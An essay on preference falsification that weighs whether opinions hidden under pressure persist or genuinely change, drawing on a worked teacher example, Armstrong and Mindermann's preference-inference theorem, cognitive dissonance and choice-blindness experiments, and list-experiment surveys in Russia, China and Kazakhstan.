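Her true preference may have been −4 all along. In that case, fear added 10 points to her public answer, and her habit of caution has continued after the danger passed, shrinking by a fifth each year. Or she may have fully come round to +6 under the old head and been hiding nothing. Her preference would then be drifting back toward −4 now that the pressure is gone, closing a fifth of the remaining distance each year.

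| Years since the pressure ended | What she says | Preference if her caution is fading | Preference if her opinion is drifting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.0 | −4 | +6.0 |
| 1 | +4.0 | −4 | +4.0 |
| 2 | +2.4 | −4 | +2.4 |
| 3 | +1.1 | −4 | +1.1 |

In both histories her public answer after n years is −4 + 10 · 0.8ⁿ. Any mixture of the two gives the same answers. For example, her preference might have been at +1 when the pressure ended, with 5 points of caution on top. If her preference drifts back and her caution fades at the same rate, she again says +4.0, +2.4 and +1.1. So the investigator can't even roughly estimate how far her preference had moved.

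If the two processes fade at different rates, an investigator who tracked her answers for long enough could detect a fast process and a slow one from the shape of the decline, but could not tell which was caution. Suppose she starts from that mixture, and one process loses half of its remaining effect each year while the other loses a tenth. She says +3.0 after one year and +1.3 after two, whichever process is faster. Her preference after two years is about 0 if caution is the fast process and about −2.8 if it is the slow one.

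When an opinion returns to exactly where it started, that is a fair reason, though not a strong one, to think the person had been hiding it and has become less cautious. An opinion that really changed could also return. Elster expected adaptive preferences to reverse when the available options change back, and the teacher may still have weaker pupils like those who bothered her at twenty-five, so they may bother her again.

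In both histories, her earlier preference was −4 and her later free preference will be close to −4. They differ in her unobserved preference during the first few years after the pressure ends. An investigator who wants to know where she will settle can wait, and by the fifth year she will be criticizing the lists openly in either case. But if the new head holds a secret ballot in the first week, her vote will depend on which history is true.

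### What would separate them

The obvious test is to watch what the teacher does where she faces no risk. Suppose she also teaches a weekend class for adults in a distant town, where nobody knows her school and she can choose whether to post her students' ranks. In the week the pressure ends, a teacher at −4 should not post them and a teacher at +6 should. The test assumes that she stops being cautious when she leaves town. If she censors herself out of habit, she may post the ranks there just as she praises them at school. The test also assumes that she sees the two classes as alike, but she may think adults can handle a public ranking better than children can.

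An experimenter could instead randomly assign half of the teachers in a group of schools to answer a signed questionnaire and the other half an anonymous one, so that the two halves should otherwise be alike on average. If everyone is like the teacher with fading caution, the anonymous answers will average 10 points lower than the signed ones when the pressure ends, 8 points lower a year later and 6.4 a year after that. If everyone has changed, there will be no gap in any year.

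This assumes that people believe the promise of anonymity, and that anonymity changes their fear without changing what they are thinking about. Suppose all the teachers are secretly at −4, but only half trust the questionnaire and the rest still answer +6. The anonymous answers then average +1, the same as if everyone trusted it and half were at −4 while half had moved to +6. List experiments, which hide each person's answer within a total, reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. Random assignment also reveals only group averages, and if one teacher fills in both forms, she may try to make her second answer consistent with her first.

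Spillover into unrelated choices would provide a third kind of evidence. A teacher who has come to approve of public ranking might choose a swimming club for her daughter that pins up every child's times, while a teacher who is only protecting her career has no reason to. The investigator has to know which other choices go with an opinion of the lists. A teacher who changed her mind because she thought the lists raised exam marks might not care how a swimming club is run, and another may detest the lists but have liked competitive swimming since childhood. A record of choices from before the pressure began would help identify the second teacher, but not the first.

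Scientific tests normally depend on assumptions. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that a hypothesis predicts something observable only in combination with other hypotheses. If the teachers' signed and anonymous answers match, the investigator can reject only the combined claim that the teachers are hiding their dislike and that they trust the questionnaire. A determined defender of the persistence view can still say that the teachers are hiding their dislike because they don't trust the questionnaire.

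It is harder to argue that a dislike is still hidden if several tests find no sign of it, because the tests rely on different assumptions. Distrust of a questionnaire doesn't explain a list on the wall of a weekend class. If each of the three tests had a 30 percent chance of missing a hidden dislike, and they failed independently, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But they might not fail independently, because a teacher who is cautious even in the weekend class could be just as cautious when she fills in an anonymous form or chooses a swimming club. Three agreeing tests would then be little better evidence than one.

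### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

A more general result suggests that no amount of behavior would be enough without such assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behavior regardless. Even if an observer knew what the teacher would do in every possible situation, she could love the lists, hate them or not care. To learn what she wants, the observer must assume something about how she turns her wants into actions.

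Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't reveal what that person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Any sensible account of the teacher, such as that she wants a promotion and acts fairly reasonably to get it, has a counterpart in which all her wants are reversed and she reliably pursues the opposite of what she wants. Both accounts predict the same behavior, and the second program is hardly longer, since it needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't determine even whether she is for or against the lists.

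They also argue that sensible accounts are more complex than some absurd ones, such as an account in which a person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. This claim is less secure, since they state it as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. Someone could also make a similar argument about physics by replacing the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, and few physicists would lose confidence in gravity as a result.

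In an appendix to the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case closer to the teacher's. They imagine a person whose behavior someone else can override, whether mildly, through manipulative advertising, or drastically, through brain surgery. On one account, she acts rationally throughout, but her aims change once the override begins. On another, her aims stay the same and her behavior stops serving them. Both accounts predict everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the account with changed aims very unlikely, but they base this on ordinary intuitions about people, not on her behavior.

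In the teacher's case, the theorem is less worrying than it sounds. Few investigators would hesitate to assume that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, and that assumption rules out the reversed account. But it doesn't help them choose between fading caution and a drifting opinion, because both are ordinary. For that, they need a narrower and less certain assumption, such as how long fear usually lasts after the danger has passed.

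The theorem also applies only to behavior, so looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has exactly the two cards he needs for four tens. She would stay in if she wanted Bob's money and was relying on the odds, which favor her. She would also stay in if she was attracted to Bob, hoped to flatter him by losing, and had concluded from his confident manner that he held the tens. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether it calculated the odds or studied Bob's manner, as long as the program's labels meant what they appeared to mean. A human Alice would be harder to check because her brain has no labels.

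In practice, friends would watch how Alice played when she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that her friends could learn what she wanted this way, but only because people already assume so much about one another. Similarly, in the weekend class example, a bare wall counts as evidence of dislike because the investigator assumes that someone with nothing to fear does roughly what she wants.

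### Stable tastes underneath

Some economists would say that changed preferences are never the best explanation. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people." When someone's behavior changes, they look for a change in how much money, time or effort her options require.

Stigler and Becker give the example of a person who likes good music more the more of it she hears. They say that she wants music for the appreciation she gets from it, and that she produces this appreciation from her time and her accumulated skill as a listener, which they call consumption capital. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three. Once she is experienced, each unit takes her twenty minutes instead of an hour, so she listens more, although she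 values each unit exactly as before.

They treat habits similarly. People invest in knowledge and skills suited to their surroundings, and when the surroundings change, they can shed much of that investment only slowly. The teacher has spent twenty years learning which remarks are safe and how to defend the lists to a doubtful parent. When the pressure ends, she still has those skills and has had little practice at criticism. This fits the history in which fading caution hides a fixed preference of −4. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) later extended the idea by dividing such capital into a personal stock, built up from past experience, and a social stock, which comes from other people's influence. A new head might change the teacher's social surroundings in a week but leave her personal stock almost unchanged.

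Stigler and Becker's approach doesn't imply that the teacher's hidden dislike of the exam lists survived. The tastes they hold fixed are for things like music appreciation, not for concert tickets, and an opinion of the lists resembles a demand for tickets. Suppose the teacher has always wanted her pupils to learn and her colleagues to respect her. At twenty-five, she opposed the lists because they seemed to discourage pupils. By forty-five, she defends them so well that she earns respect with almost no effort, and she would sincerely vote to keep them. Her deeper tastes haven't changed, but her opinion of the lists has gone from −4 to +4.9. Stigler and Becker can describe case B as easily as case A, so their approach doesn't show which one happened.

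The persistence view is even harder to defend if everyone has the same tastes. The teacher would then share her deepest tastes with the head who punished her colleagues. An investigator who recovered those tastes would have found something that survived the pressure, but it would not explain why she had disagreed with the head.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) offers a more careful way to say what has survived. In its most restrictive model, a person's preferences change only because she gets new information. Another model also lets her prior beliefs change, and the most general lets her fundamental desires change too. If the teacher came to support the lists because she heard that they raised marks, her preference about the lists has changed but her fundamental desires have not. Whether she is an example of change or persistence therefore depends on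 whether the question is about the lists or about what she ultimately cares about.

Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof," and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They object that changing tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom," so that an economist can account for anything by saying that people started to want something else. This is a reasonable objection to careless uses of the change view, but it doesn't favor hiding in the worked example, because both histories have three adjustable quantities. The hiding history has a starting amount of caution, a rate at which it fades and an underlying preference, while the change history has a starting preference, a rate of drift and a point where the preference settles.

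Their approach is testable when it predicts that older people will adapt less to a permanent change, partly because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. Suppose two teachers have each praised the lists for twenty years, and one will retire in two years and the other in twenty. If they are slow to speak freely because of old investments, the younger one should change her answers faster. If their opinions are drifting back by a fifth a year, they should change at the same speed. If they still fear losing a promotion, the older one should speak up sooner because she has less career left to lose. If a defender of stable tastes accepted any of these results and adjusted the capital to fit, the claim would no longer be testable.

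### Three grades of equivalence

Many explanations fit what the teacher says. Whether this means there is no fact about what she wants depends on how much more evidence they would still fit.

Two explanations may fit a single data set equally well, as cases A and B both fit ten answers of +6, but better data would tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example. If children who play a lot of violent video games are also aggressive in the playground, that alone doesn't show whether the games cause the aggression or something else, such as being bullied, leads to both, but nobody would infer that there is no fact about what makes the children aggressive.

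Explanations may also be equivalent in *all feasible data*, meaning all the data anyone could actually collect. Suppose the teacher dies in the tenth year, still under the old head, and leaves no diary and no friend she confided in. Nobody can now give her an anonymous questionnaire, but it still seems that she either would or wouldn't have voted against the lists in a secret ballot the week before she died. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare the study of minds to archaeology, where the evidence is pots and other remains but the subject is how people lived. A society had a way of life even if none of its remains survive.

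The evidence that can feasibly be gathered also changes over time. Dietrich and List point out that the Higgs boson was purely theoretical for years, until physicists built instruments that could detect it. In the teacher's case, a bundle of letters in her sister's attic might be enough to show whether she hid her view or changed it.

The strongest grade is equivalence *in principle*, where no possible observation would favor one explanation over the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't reach this grade, because it covers everything a person might do but not what goes on inside her. Fading caution and a drifting opinion don't reach it either, since they imply different votes in a secret ballot that the teacher trusts. They would be equivalent in principle only if her caution never faded, controlled her secret votes and private thoughts, and left no trace in her brain. A preference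 of −4 with 10 points of such caution would then be indistinguishable from a preference of +6.

Even then, it doesn't follow that there is no fact about which preference she has. That conclusion also requires the premise that two descriptions describe the same facts if no possible evidence could distinguish them. According to Dietrich and List, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold a stronger version, on which two theories are equivalent if they predict the same choices. Dietrich and List reject it because they think a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. They also think it is a fallacy to infer that something doesn't exist because nobody can observe it. Electrons are not directly observable, and few people doubt that they are real.

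They do accept that sometimes there is no fact to find. Economists can assign numbers to a person's preferences from her choices between gambles, but if they double all the numbers or add 10 to each, the new numbers fit her choices equally well. Most economists therefore think there is no fact about whether she values one outcome exactly twice as much as another. Philosophers of physics face similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* cites John Norton's argument that one standard example of rival theories that fit the same evidence is really a single theory in two notations.

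If caution is total and permanent, the difference between hiding a dislike and no longer having it might also be only a difference in notation. Dennett and Schwitzgebel would probably say so, because they think having a preference is largely a matter of what a person would do, say and feel, and this dislike would never affect any of those. Someone who thinks of preferences as states that cause behavior could still ask whether the teacher has two opposed states in her head or only one. But if she had two, it should be possible in principle to find them, so the two explanations wouldn't be equivalent in principle.

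The actual teacher is far from this extreme. Her caution began at some point, for a reason, and she probably isn't cautious in every situation. So the difficulty of telling whether she is hiding her dislike or has lost it doesn't support the construction view. Evidence for that view has to come from elsewhere, such as from people who contradict themselves when they have nothing to fear.

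## Whether saying a thing changes what the speaker wants

The change view depends on the claim that people's private preferences move toward what they say in public. Kuran and Sandholm assumed this in their equations, but psychologists have been testing it since the early 1950s. Typically they get volunteers to express an opinion they don't hold, then ask them in private what they think. Experimenters know more about these volunteers than anyone knows about the teacher, because they can often find out what the volunteers thought beforehand and can compare them with similar people who never had to pretend. But most of the experiments last about an hour, whereas the teacher has been praising the exam lists for twenty years.

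### Going along for different reasons

In Kelman's 1958 experiment, described in the first section, students who had heard a speaker with power over rewards agreed with him only when he would see their answers. Kelman also predicted how each kind of influence ends. A person who went along for a reward stops when she thinks the rewards have changed. If she went along to maintain a relationship, she stops when the relationship no longer satisfies her in the same way. If she accepted a view because it fitted her values, she gives it up only when she sees a better way to serve them.

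The head of the teacher's school controls promotions, so the model predicts that the teacher's praise is compliance and will stop soon after the head leaves. It predicts that the change would last longer if a colleague she trusted gave her good reasons for the lists. Kelman found some support for this in another experiment, published in 1960, about a new science education program. Some students heard that groups they admired supported the program, and others heard how it would encourage personal responsibility. The students who heard about responsibility formed attitudes that depended less on having the speaker in mind, and they applied those attitudes more readily to other issues.

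In Kelman's doctoral research, published in 1953, seventh-graders heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays. Kelman pressed some of them to agree with the speaker, using strong instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and left others much freer. The pupils under more pressure wrote more essays agreeing with the speaker, but the freer pupils changed their attitudes more. This was true even among pupils who had written against the speaker, so writing in agreement can't explain all of the change.

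### One dollar or twenty

A weakness of the comic-book experiment was that the pupils chose whether to comply, so those who complied for a large reward may have differed from those who complied for a small one. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tried to get nearly everyone to comply. They recruited 71 male students at Stanford, who spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools with one hand and another half hour turning wooden pegs a quarter turn at a time.

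The experimenter then told most of the students that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. This participant, who was really working for the experimenters, objected that a friend had found the tasks boring. Most of the students assured her that the tasks were interesting. Afterwards an interviewer, who appeared to be conducting a separate survey for the psychology department, asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

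| What the student did | Average rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Told nobody anything | −0.45 |
| Called the tasks fun for $1 | +1.35 |
| Called the tasks fun for $20 | −0.05 |

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance had predicted that students paid $1 to lie would change their opinions more than students paid $20. In the theory, a student's discomfort depends on the fraction D/(D + C), where D is everything she knows that clashes with what she said and C is everything that fits with it, including rewards and threats. If D is 1 and $1 makes C equal to 1, the fraction is a half. If $20 makes C equal to 4, the fraction is a fifth. A student paid $20 knows why she lied, so she has less need to decide that she was telling the truth.

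If this is right, pressure changes opinions most when it is only just strong enough to make people say what they don't believe. The teacher could tell herself that she praises the lists to protect her career, and still dislike them. A colleague who praises them only to avoid an awkward lunch would be more likely to end up believing what he says. Hidden opinions would then survive better under a dictatorship than under mild social pressure, so the persistence view could be right about Eastern Europe but not about much milder self-censorship.

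One rival explanation was that the students paid $1 had convinced themselves by arguing harder, but recordings of their conversations didn't support it. Irving Janis and Bert King had found that people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved toward it more than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared one. They thought the speakers convinced themselves by thinking up arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded their students' conversations, and raters who didn't know what each student had received found those paid $20 slightly more persuasive, if anything.

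The evidence is still thin. Each average comes from only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 others, for reasons such as being suspicious, refusing the job or telling the woman the truth. Seven of the 11 were in the $1 group. If those seven were included and rated the tasks as the control group did, the $1 average would fall from 1.35 to about 0.88. The students had also first handled the spools and pegs only an hour earlier, so they had no long-standing opinion to defend.

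### The same idea in 39 laboratories

Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. They asked people to write an essay against their own view, and reminded only some that they could say no. Someone who knows she could have refused can't blame the experimenter for what she wrote, so she should feel more discomfort and change her mind more. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind, with ten students in each group.

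Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment in a modified form with 4,898 students in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. A comparison group suggested other policies for a committee to look into. Nearly all the laboratories had asked the students' opinions at least a week earlier. Ratings run from 1 (strongly against the increase) to 9 (strongly for it).

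| What the student wrote | Before | After | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees, after a reminder that they could refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for higher fees, on instruction | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics, after the same reminder | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

(The last column covers only students who answered both times, so it doesn't exactly match the difference between the other two.)

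Students who knew they could refuse ended up no more favorable to higher fees than students who had simply received an instruction, so the prediction about freedom failed. The prediction that writing changes attitudes held. Students who got the reminder and argued for higher fees ended up about half a point more favorable than those who wrote about something else. That difference is between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's ratings differ, compared with 2.4 standard deviations for Croyle and Cooper's effect. The comparison group also became half a point more favorable, so comparing only opinions before and after would have made the effect of writing look twice as large.

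It is less clear why writing worked. Students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted than the comparison group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who could refuse, the most conflicted ended up the least favorable to the increase, which is odd if people change their minds to relieve the conflict. The strongest opponents may have felt most conflicted and been hardest to move. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that the students had persuaded themselves, as Janis and King supposed. If they had, the teacher, who has to produce reasons for doubtful parents, is more likely to be converted than a colleague who only claps when the head mentions the lists.

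Some critics thought the replication had not tested freedom properly. Students who had simply received the instruction still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 on a nine-point scale, so perhaps both groups felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had reported support for the theory even though their supposedly unfree groups had felt freer than that. Other critics found that students who felt freer had changed their opinions more after arguing for higher fees. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people with strong opinions may both feel less free to write against them and be less likely to change them.

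They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this type. Only three had at least 50 people in each group, and many had around ten, so the large effects they reported deserve little trust. The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test the comparison between $1 and $20. If freedom to refuse makes no difference, there is less reason to believe that a small payment works by leaving people without an excuse, but testing that would require repeating the experiment with different payments.

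### Choices that reveal a preference

People also seem to change what they want after an ordinary choice made without pressure. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. On average, the women rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. For decades psychologists treated this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

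Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern can appear even when everyone's preferences stay fixed. Suppose a woman likes a toaster at 6 out of 10 and a coffee maker at 4, but her ratings are imprecise and she happens to give both a 5. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her answers are likely to be closer to 6 and 4. The gap has grown from nothing to about 2 points, but her preferences haven't changed, and her choice only revealed how her first ratings were wrong.

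To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing. These people's ratings also spread apart in favor of the option they later picked, and the choice can't have influenced those ratings because it came after them.

Other researchers then tried to avoid this flaw. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that they were told had appeared on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had shown only meaningless symbols, so the choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. People still rated the destination they believed they had picked more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had picked for them. In 2012 Sharot's group reported that changes in preference after choosing between destinations were still detectable about three years later. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies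 that avoided the flaw and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

Choosing probably does change preferences a little, and some of the change can last. But the people in these studies mostly chose between things they liked about equally, and nobody had threatened them. The studies therefore apply less well to the teacher, who already disliked the lists at twenty-five, than to a new colleague who has no firm opinion, praises the lists in his first week and then finds that he rather likes them.

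### Moving toward what others seem to want

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) studied a slower kind of change, among Princeton students who thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were. Most students thought this, so most were wrong about the others. In one study, Prentice and Miller questioned roughly 50 second-year students in September and again in December. Over the term, the men's own attitudes moved toward the attitude they mistakenly attributed to everyone else, but the women's did not.

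This resembles the teacher's situation more closely than an essay about tuition fees does. The men lived for months among people whose real opinions they misjudged, and many had presumably gone along with drinking that bothered them. But they were not randomly assigned to go along with it, and they may have become more comfortable because they got used to the parties. They may also have started giving the answer they thought was normal. A change in half of a small sample is a weak basis for a general rule.

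An experiment by Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu (2014) measured how long conformity lasts. Participants rated the attractiveness of faces and, after each rating, learned what a group of their peers had supposedly said. They rated the same faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. The peers' ratings still influenced theirs after one day and after three, but not after a week. A change that appears three days later, when the peers are absent, is more than politeness, but it is much too short-lived to explain, by itself, how someone could lose an opinion for good.

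Conformity lasted far longer in an older experiment. Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light moved. The light was still but appeared to drift, and members of a group soon settled on a common estimate. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook chapter *9.1 How Others Influence Our Behavior*, people brought back alone a year later still gave the group's estimate.

The results may differ because of what people could base their answers on. Someone judging a face can look at it again and form a new response, but someone estimating the movement of a stationary light has only their earlier answer to rely on. The teacher is more like the people judging faces, because she sees the exam lists and her pupils every working day. An opinion on something remote, such as a foreign war, may be more like an estimate of the light. This is only a guess, because the two experiments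 differ in many other ways.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In most of these experiments, people knew what they had said or chosen, but Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) deceived people about their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. When people missed a swap, they usually explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected woman had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

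Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, so Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) turned to politics. They asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly altered some of the answers to indicate the opposite position. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Those who didn't notice tended to move toward the false answer, and the shift was still measurable a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

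This is some of the best evidence that arguing for a political position can change a person's opinion for longer than an afternoon. Like the larger replication, it suggests that producing reasons is what matters. But the participants defended the false answers because they believed the answers were their own, whereas someone who falsifies her preference knows she is lying. At twenty-five the teacher could not have mistaken her praise for her opinion. Twenty years later, having repeated the praise hundreds of times and never mentioned her dislike to anyone, she may remember the praise better. If she then asks herself what she thinks of the lists, she could mistake the praise for her own opinion, as Strandberg's participants did with the false answers, even though no one has tricked her.

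A defender of the construction view could instead say that people who accepted an altered answer may have had no firm opinion on that issue, so arguing for the answer gave them an opinion rather than replacing one. But people objected to half of the alterations, which they would have had no reason to do if they invented their opinions on every occasion.

### Preferences that the experimenter assigns

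Researchers running these experiments have to ask people what they really think, and participants may be hiding something from the researchers too. The economists John Duffy and Jonathan Lafky avoided this problem by assigning the preferences themselves. Members of a group repeatedly chose between two options. Each member earned money for choosing her assigned option, and more money the more other members made the same choice as she did. The assigned preferences changed during the game, so most members could be choosing an option that most of them no longer preferred.

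A hypothetical game shows how such a group can get stuck. Suppose an experimenter pays ten people $3 each for choosing the option they prefer, plus 50 cents for every other person who makes the same choice. All ten now prefer B but still choose A. Each earns $4.50 and would earn only $3 by switching alone, but if everyone switched together, each would earn $7.50. Someone who keeps choosing A is falsifying her preference in Kuran's sense, and the experimenter can be certain of it because the payments define what she prefers.

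The same feature means the experiment can't help decide between the persistence view and the change view. However often the subject chooses A, she will still earn $3 for choosing B. If she grew fond of A and chose it when that lost her money, the experimenters would record her choice as a mistake. Duffy and Lafky can study how concealment spreads and ends, but the hidden preference survives in their laboratory because they keep paying subjects according to it. Real preferences aren't set by a payment schedule, so an investigator can't look up whether the teacher's private dislike is still there.

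### From five minutes to twenty years

By the most reliable estimate, arguing against one's own view shifts it by half a point on a nine-point scale immediately afterward. That wouldn't convert anyone with a firm opinion: the students who argued for higher fees finished at about 2.6, still well below the neutral point of 5. Whether repetition would convert them depends mostly on how quickly each small change fades.

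Suppose the teacher starts at 3 on the same scale and moves half a point toward supporting the lists each time she defends them. The next table shows her opinion just before each defense, after it has settled into a regular pattern.

| | She defends the lists once a week | She defends them every day |
|---|---|---|
| The change halves every day | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| The change halves every week | 3.5 | 7.8 |

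If the effect fades about as fast as conformity did in the experiment with faces, twenty years of praise hardly change what she wants. If it fades more slowly and she praises the lists every day, she becomes a sincere supporter. The calculation assumes that the hundredth repetition affects her as much as the first, which probably exaggerates the effect, since by then she is unlikely to be thinking of new arguments. No experiment has measured the effect over hundreds of repetitions, so the evidence doesn't show which cell of the table describes her.

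Even in the last cell, her conversion lasts only if it is continually renewed. After a six-week summer holiday in which she never mentioned the lists, she would be back at about 3.1. In secret ballots, she would honestly express support in June and opposition at the end of August. She would have changed her mind only for as long as the pressure lasted, as in one row of the first section's table. A permanent change needs something else, such as new reasons she finds convincing or the loss of her old ones.

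Evidence from outside the laboratory could cover longer periods. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the 2024 replication, turns to studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. A conscript spends months in a role he may not have wanted, which makes him a better comparison for the teacher than a student with five minutes to write. But he also lives among new people and hears their arguments all day. If his opinions change, the cause may be the people around him rather than anything he had to say.

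The experiments are least informative about people who only keep quiet. Participants all had to say something, whether by writing an essay, recommending a boring task or defending an altered answer, and the strongest results come from those who had to think of reasons. Gavrilets and colleagues' model assumes that silence pulls an attitude toward indifference, but none of these experiments tested that assumption. Someone who has sat through twenty years of staff meetings without mentioning the lists has never had to invent an argument for them, so she has had much less opportunity than the teacher to talk herself into liking them.

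## What people express when pressure varies or ends

Laboratory experiments rarely last more than a few weeks, but governments have kept populations under pressure for decades. Researchers have surveyed people during such periods, using methods meant to get around respondents' caution. They have also compared what people said and did before and after a government fell, weakened or lost control of the news, though much else had usually changed by then too.

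### How a list experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many teachers in a district really want to keep exam lists. When she asks them directly, 90 percent say they do. She then randomly splits them into two equal groups. Each teacher in the first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I like working with younger pupils," and says only how many they agree with. The second group does the same with a fourth statement added, "Schools should keep the exam lists."

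| Statements on the list | Average number a teacher agrees with |
|---|---|
| Three harmless ones | 1.6 |
| The same three, plus the exam lists | 2.1 |

Random division should make the halves alike, so the extra 0.5 comes from the fourth statement. About 50 percent of the teachers agree with it, which suggests that another 40 percent only pretend to. If a teacher answers "two," nobody can tell whether the statement about exam lists was one of them.

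This protection fails for a teacher who agrees with nothing. Her answer of "zero" would reveal that she opposes the lists, so she may say "one" to be safe. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements that few people would reject entirely. The method is also imprecise. If the teachers' counts typically differ from the average by 0.9, an estimate from two halves of 100 teachers each has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 1,000 teachers in each half, the margin is still about 8 points.

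### List experiments in Russia and China

In early 2015 the political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to check whether Vladimir Putin was as popular as Russian polls suggested. About 87 percent of people approved of him when asked directly, and the list experiments put his approval at about 80 percent. The researchers concluded that most of his support was real. Some of the 7-point difference may not be concealment, because people sometimes give lower counts when a list is longer, regardless of what the extra statement is about.

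Two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people, found a much larger difference. About 94 percent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, but the estimate from the lists was between 65 and 70 percent. More than 85 percent agreed directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50 percent using the lists. Among people who said they wouldn't join a protest, only 8 percent gave fear as their reason when asked directly. The lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40 percent of all respondents from protesting.

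Direct questions also gave a misleading picture of which groups supported the government more. Members of ethnic minorities, who had more reason to be afraid, were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. But in the list experiments, support for him was about 20 points higher among the Han.

Earlier list experiments in China had mixed results. Wenfang Tang found no concealment when he put list questions into the Chinese part of the World Values Survey. But some of his harmless statements were easy to check, such as whether someone attends a sports match every week, and interviewers in surveys of this kind have seen respondents count on their fingers. Either could let an interviewer work out what a respondent thought of the government.

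Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, also found no concealment among university students in Beijing. Asked directly, 68.9 percent of the students said they did not completely trust the central government, compared with a list estimate of 69.7 percent. This doesn't contradict the 2020 surveys, because most of the students came from a university with a liberal reputation, and admitting to less than complete trust is much safer than opposing Xi by name. Most of the students also gave the unofficial answer openly, which left less concealment for the list method to detect.

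Even the 2020 estimates may be too high. Support was lower on lists that mentioned the system of government than on lists that named Xi, perhaps because some people were still afraid to leave Xi out of their count. But people could also sincerely like a leader more than the system he leads, as voters in democracies often do.

### Questions that people leave unanswered

Some people avoid lying by not answering. The World Values Survey lets researchers compare how often people skip questions about their government, democracy and human rights with how often they skip harmless ones, such as how satisfied they are with life. Under authoritarian governments the difference averages 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in full democracies. Most authoritarian countries have a difference similar to that of democracies, though China is a clear exception.

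These figures are only weak evidence that hidden opposition is rarer than Kuran thought, because the harshest dictatorships don't allow such surveys and the figures miss people who answer but falsify their preferences. In China, people with little education and people from the countryside are especially likely to skip the political questions. They may be afraid, or they may have no opinion, as Converse would have expected. Subtracting the rate at which people skip harmless questions is meant to allow for lack of opinion, but people can know how satisfied they are with life without ever having thought about human rights.

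Researchers can distinguish people who are afraid to give an opinion from people who don't have one by running an experiment that changes only the fear. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people online in Kazakhstan, less than two years after unrest in which hundreds of people died. He reminded about a third of them, chosen at random, that the government could access information about their online activity. He promised others that encryption would protect their answers, and gave a comparison group neither message. Everyone then answered questions about protests, sanctions against Russia and the invasion of Ukraine.

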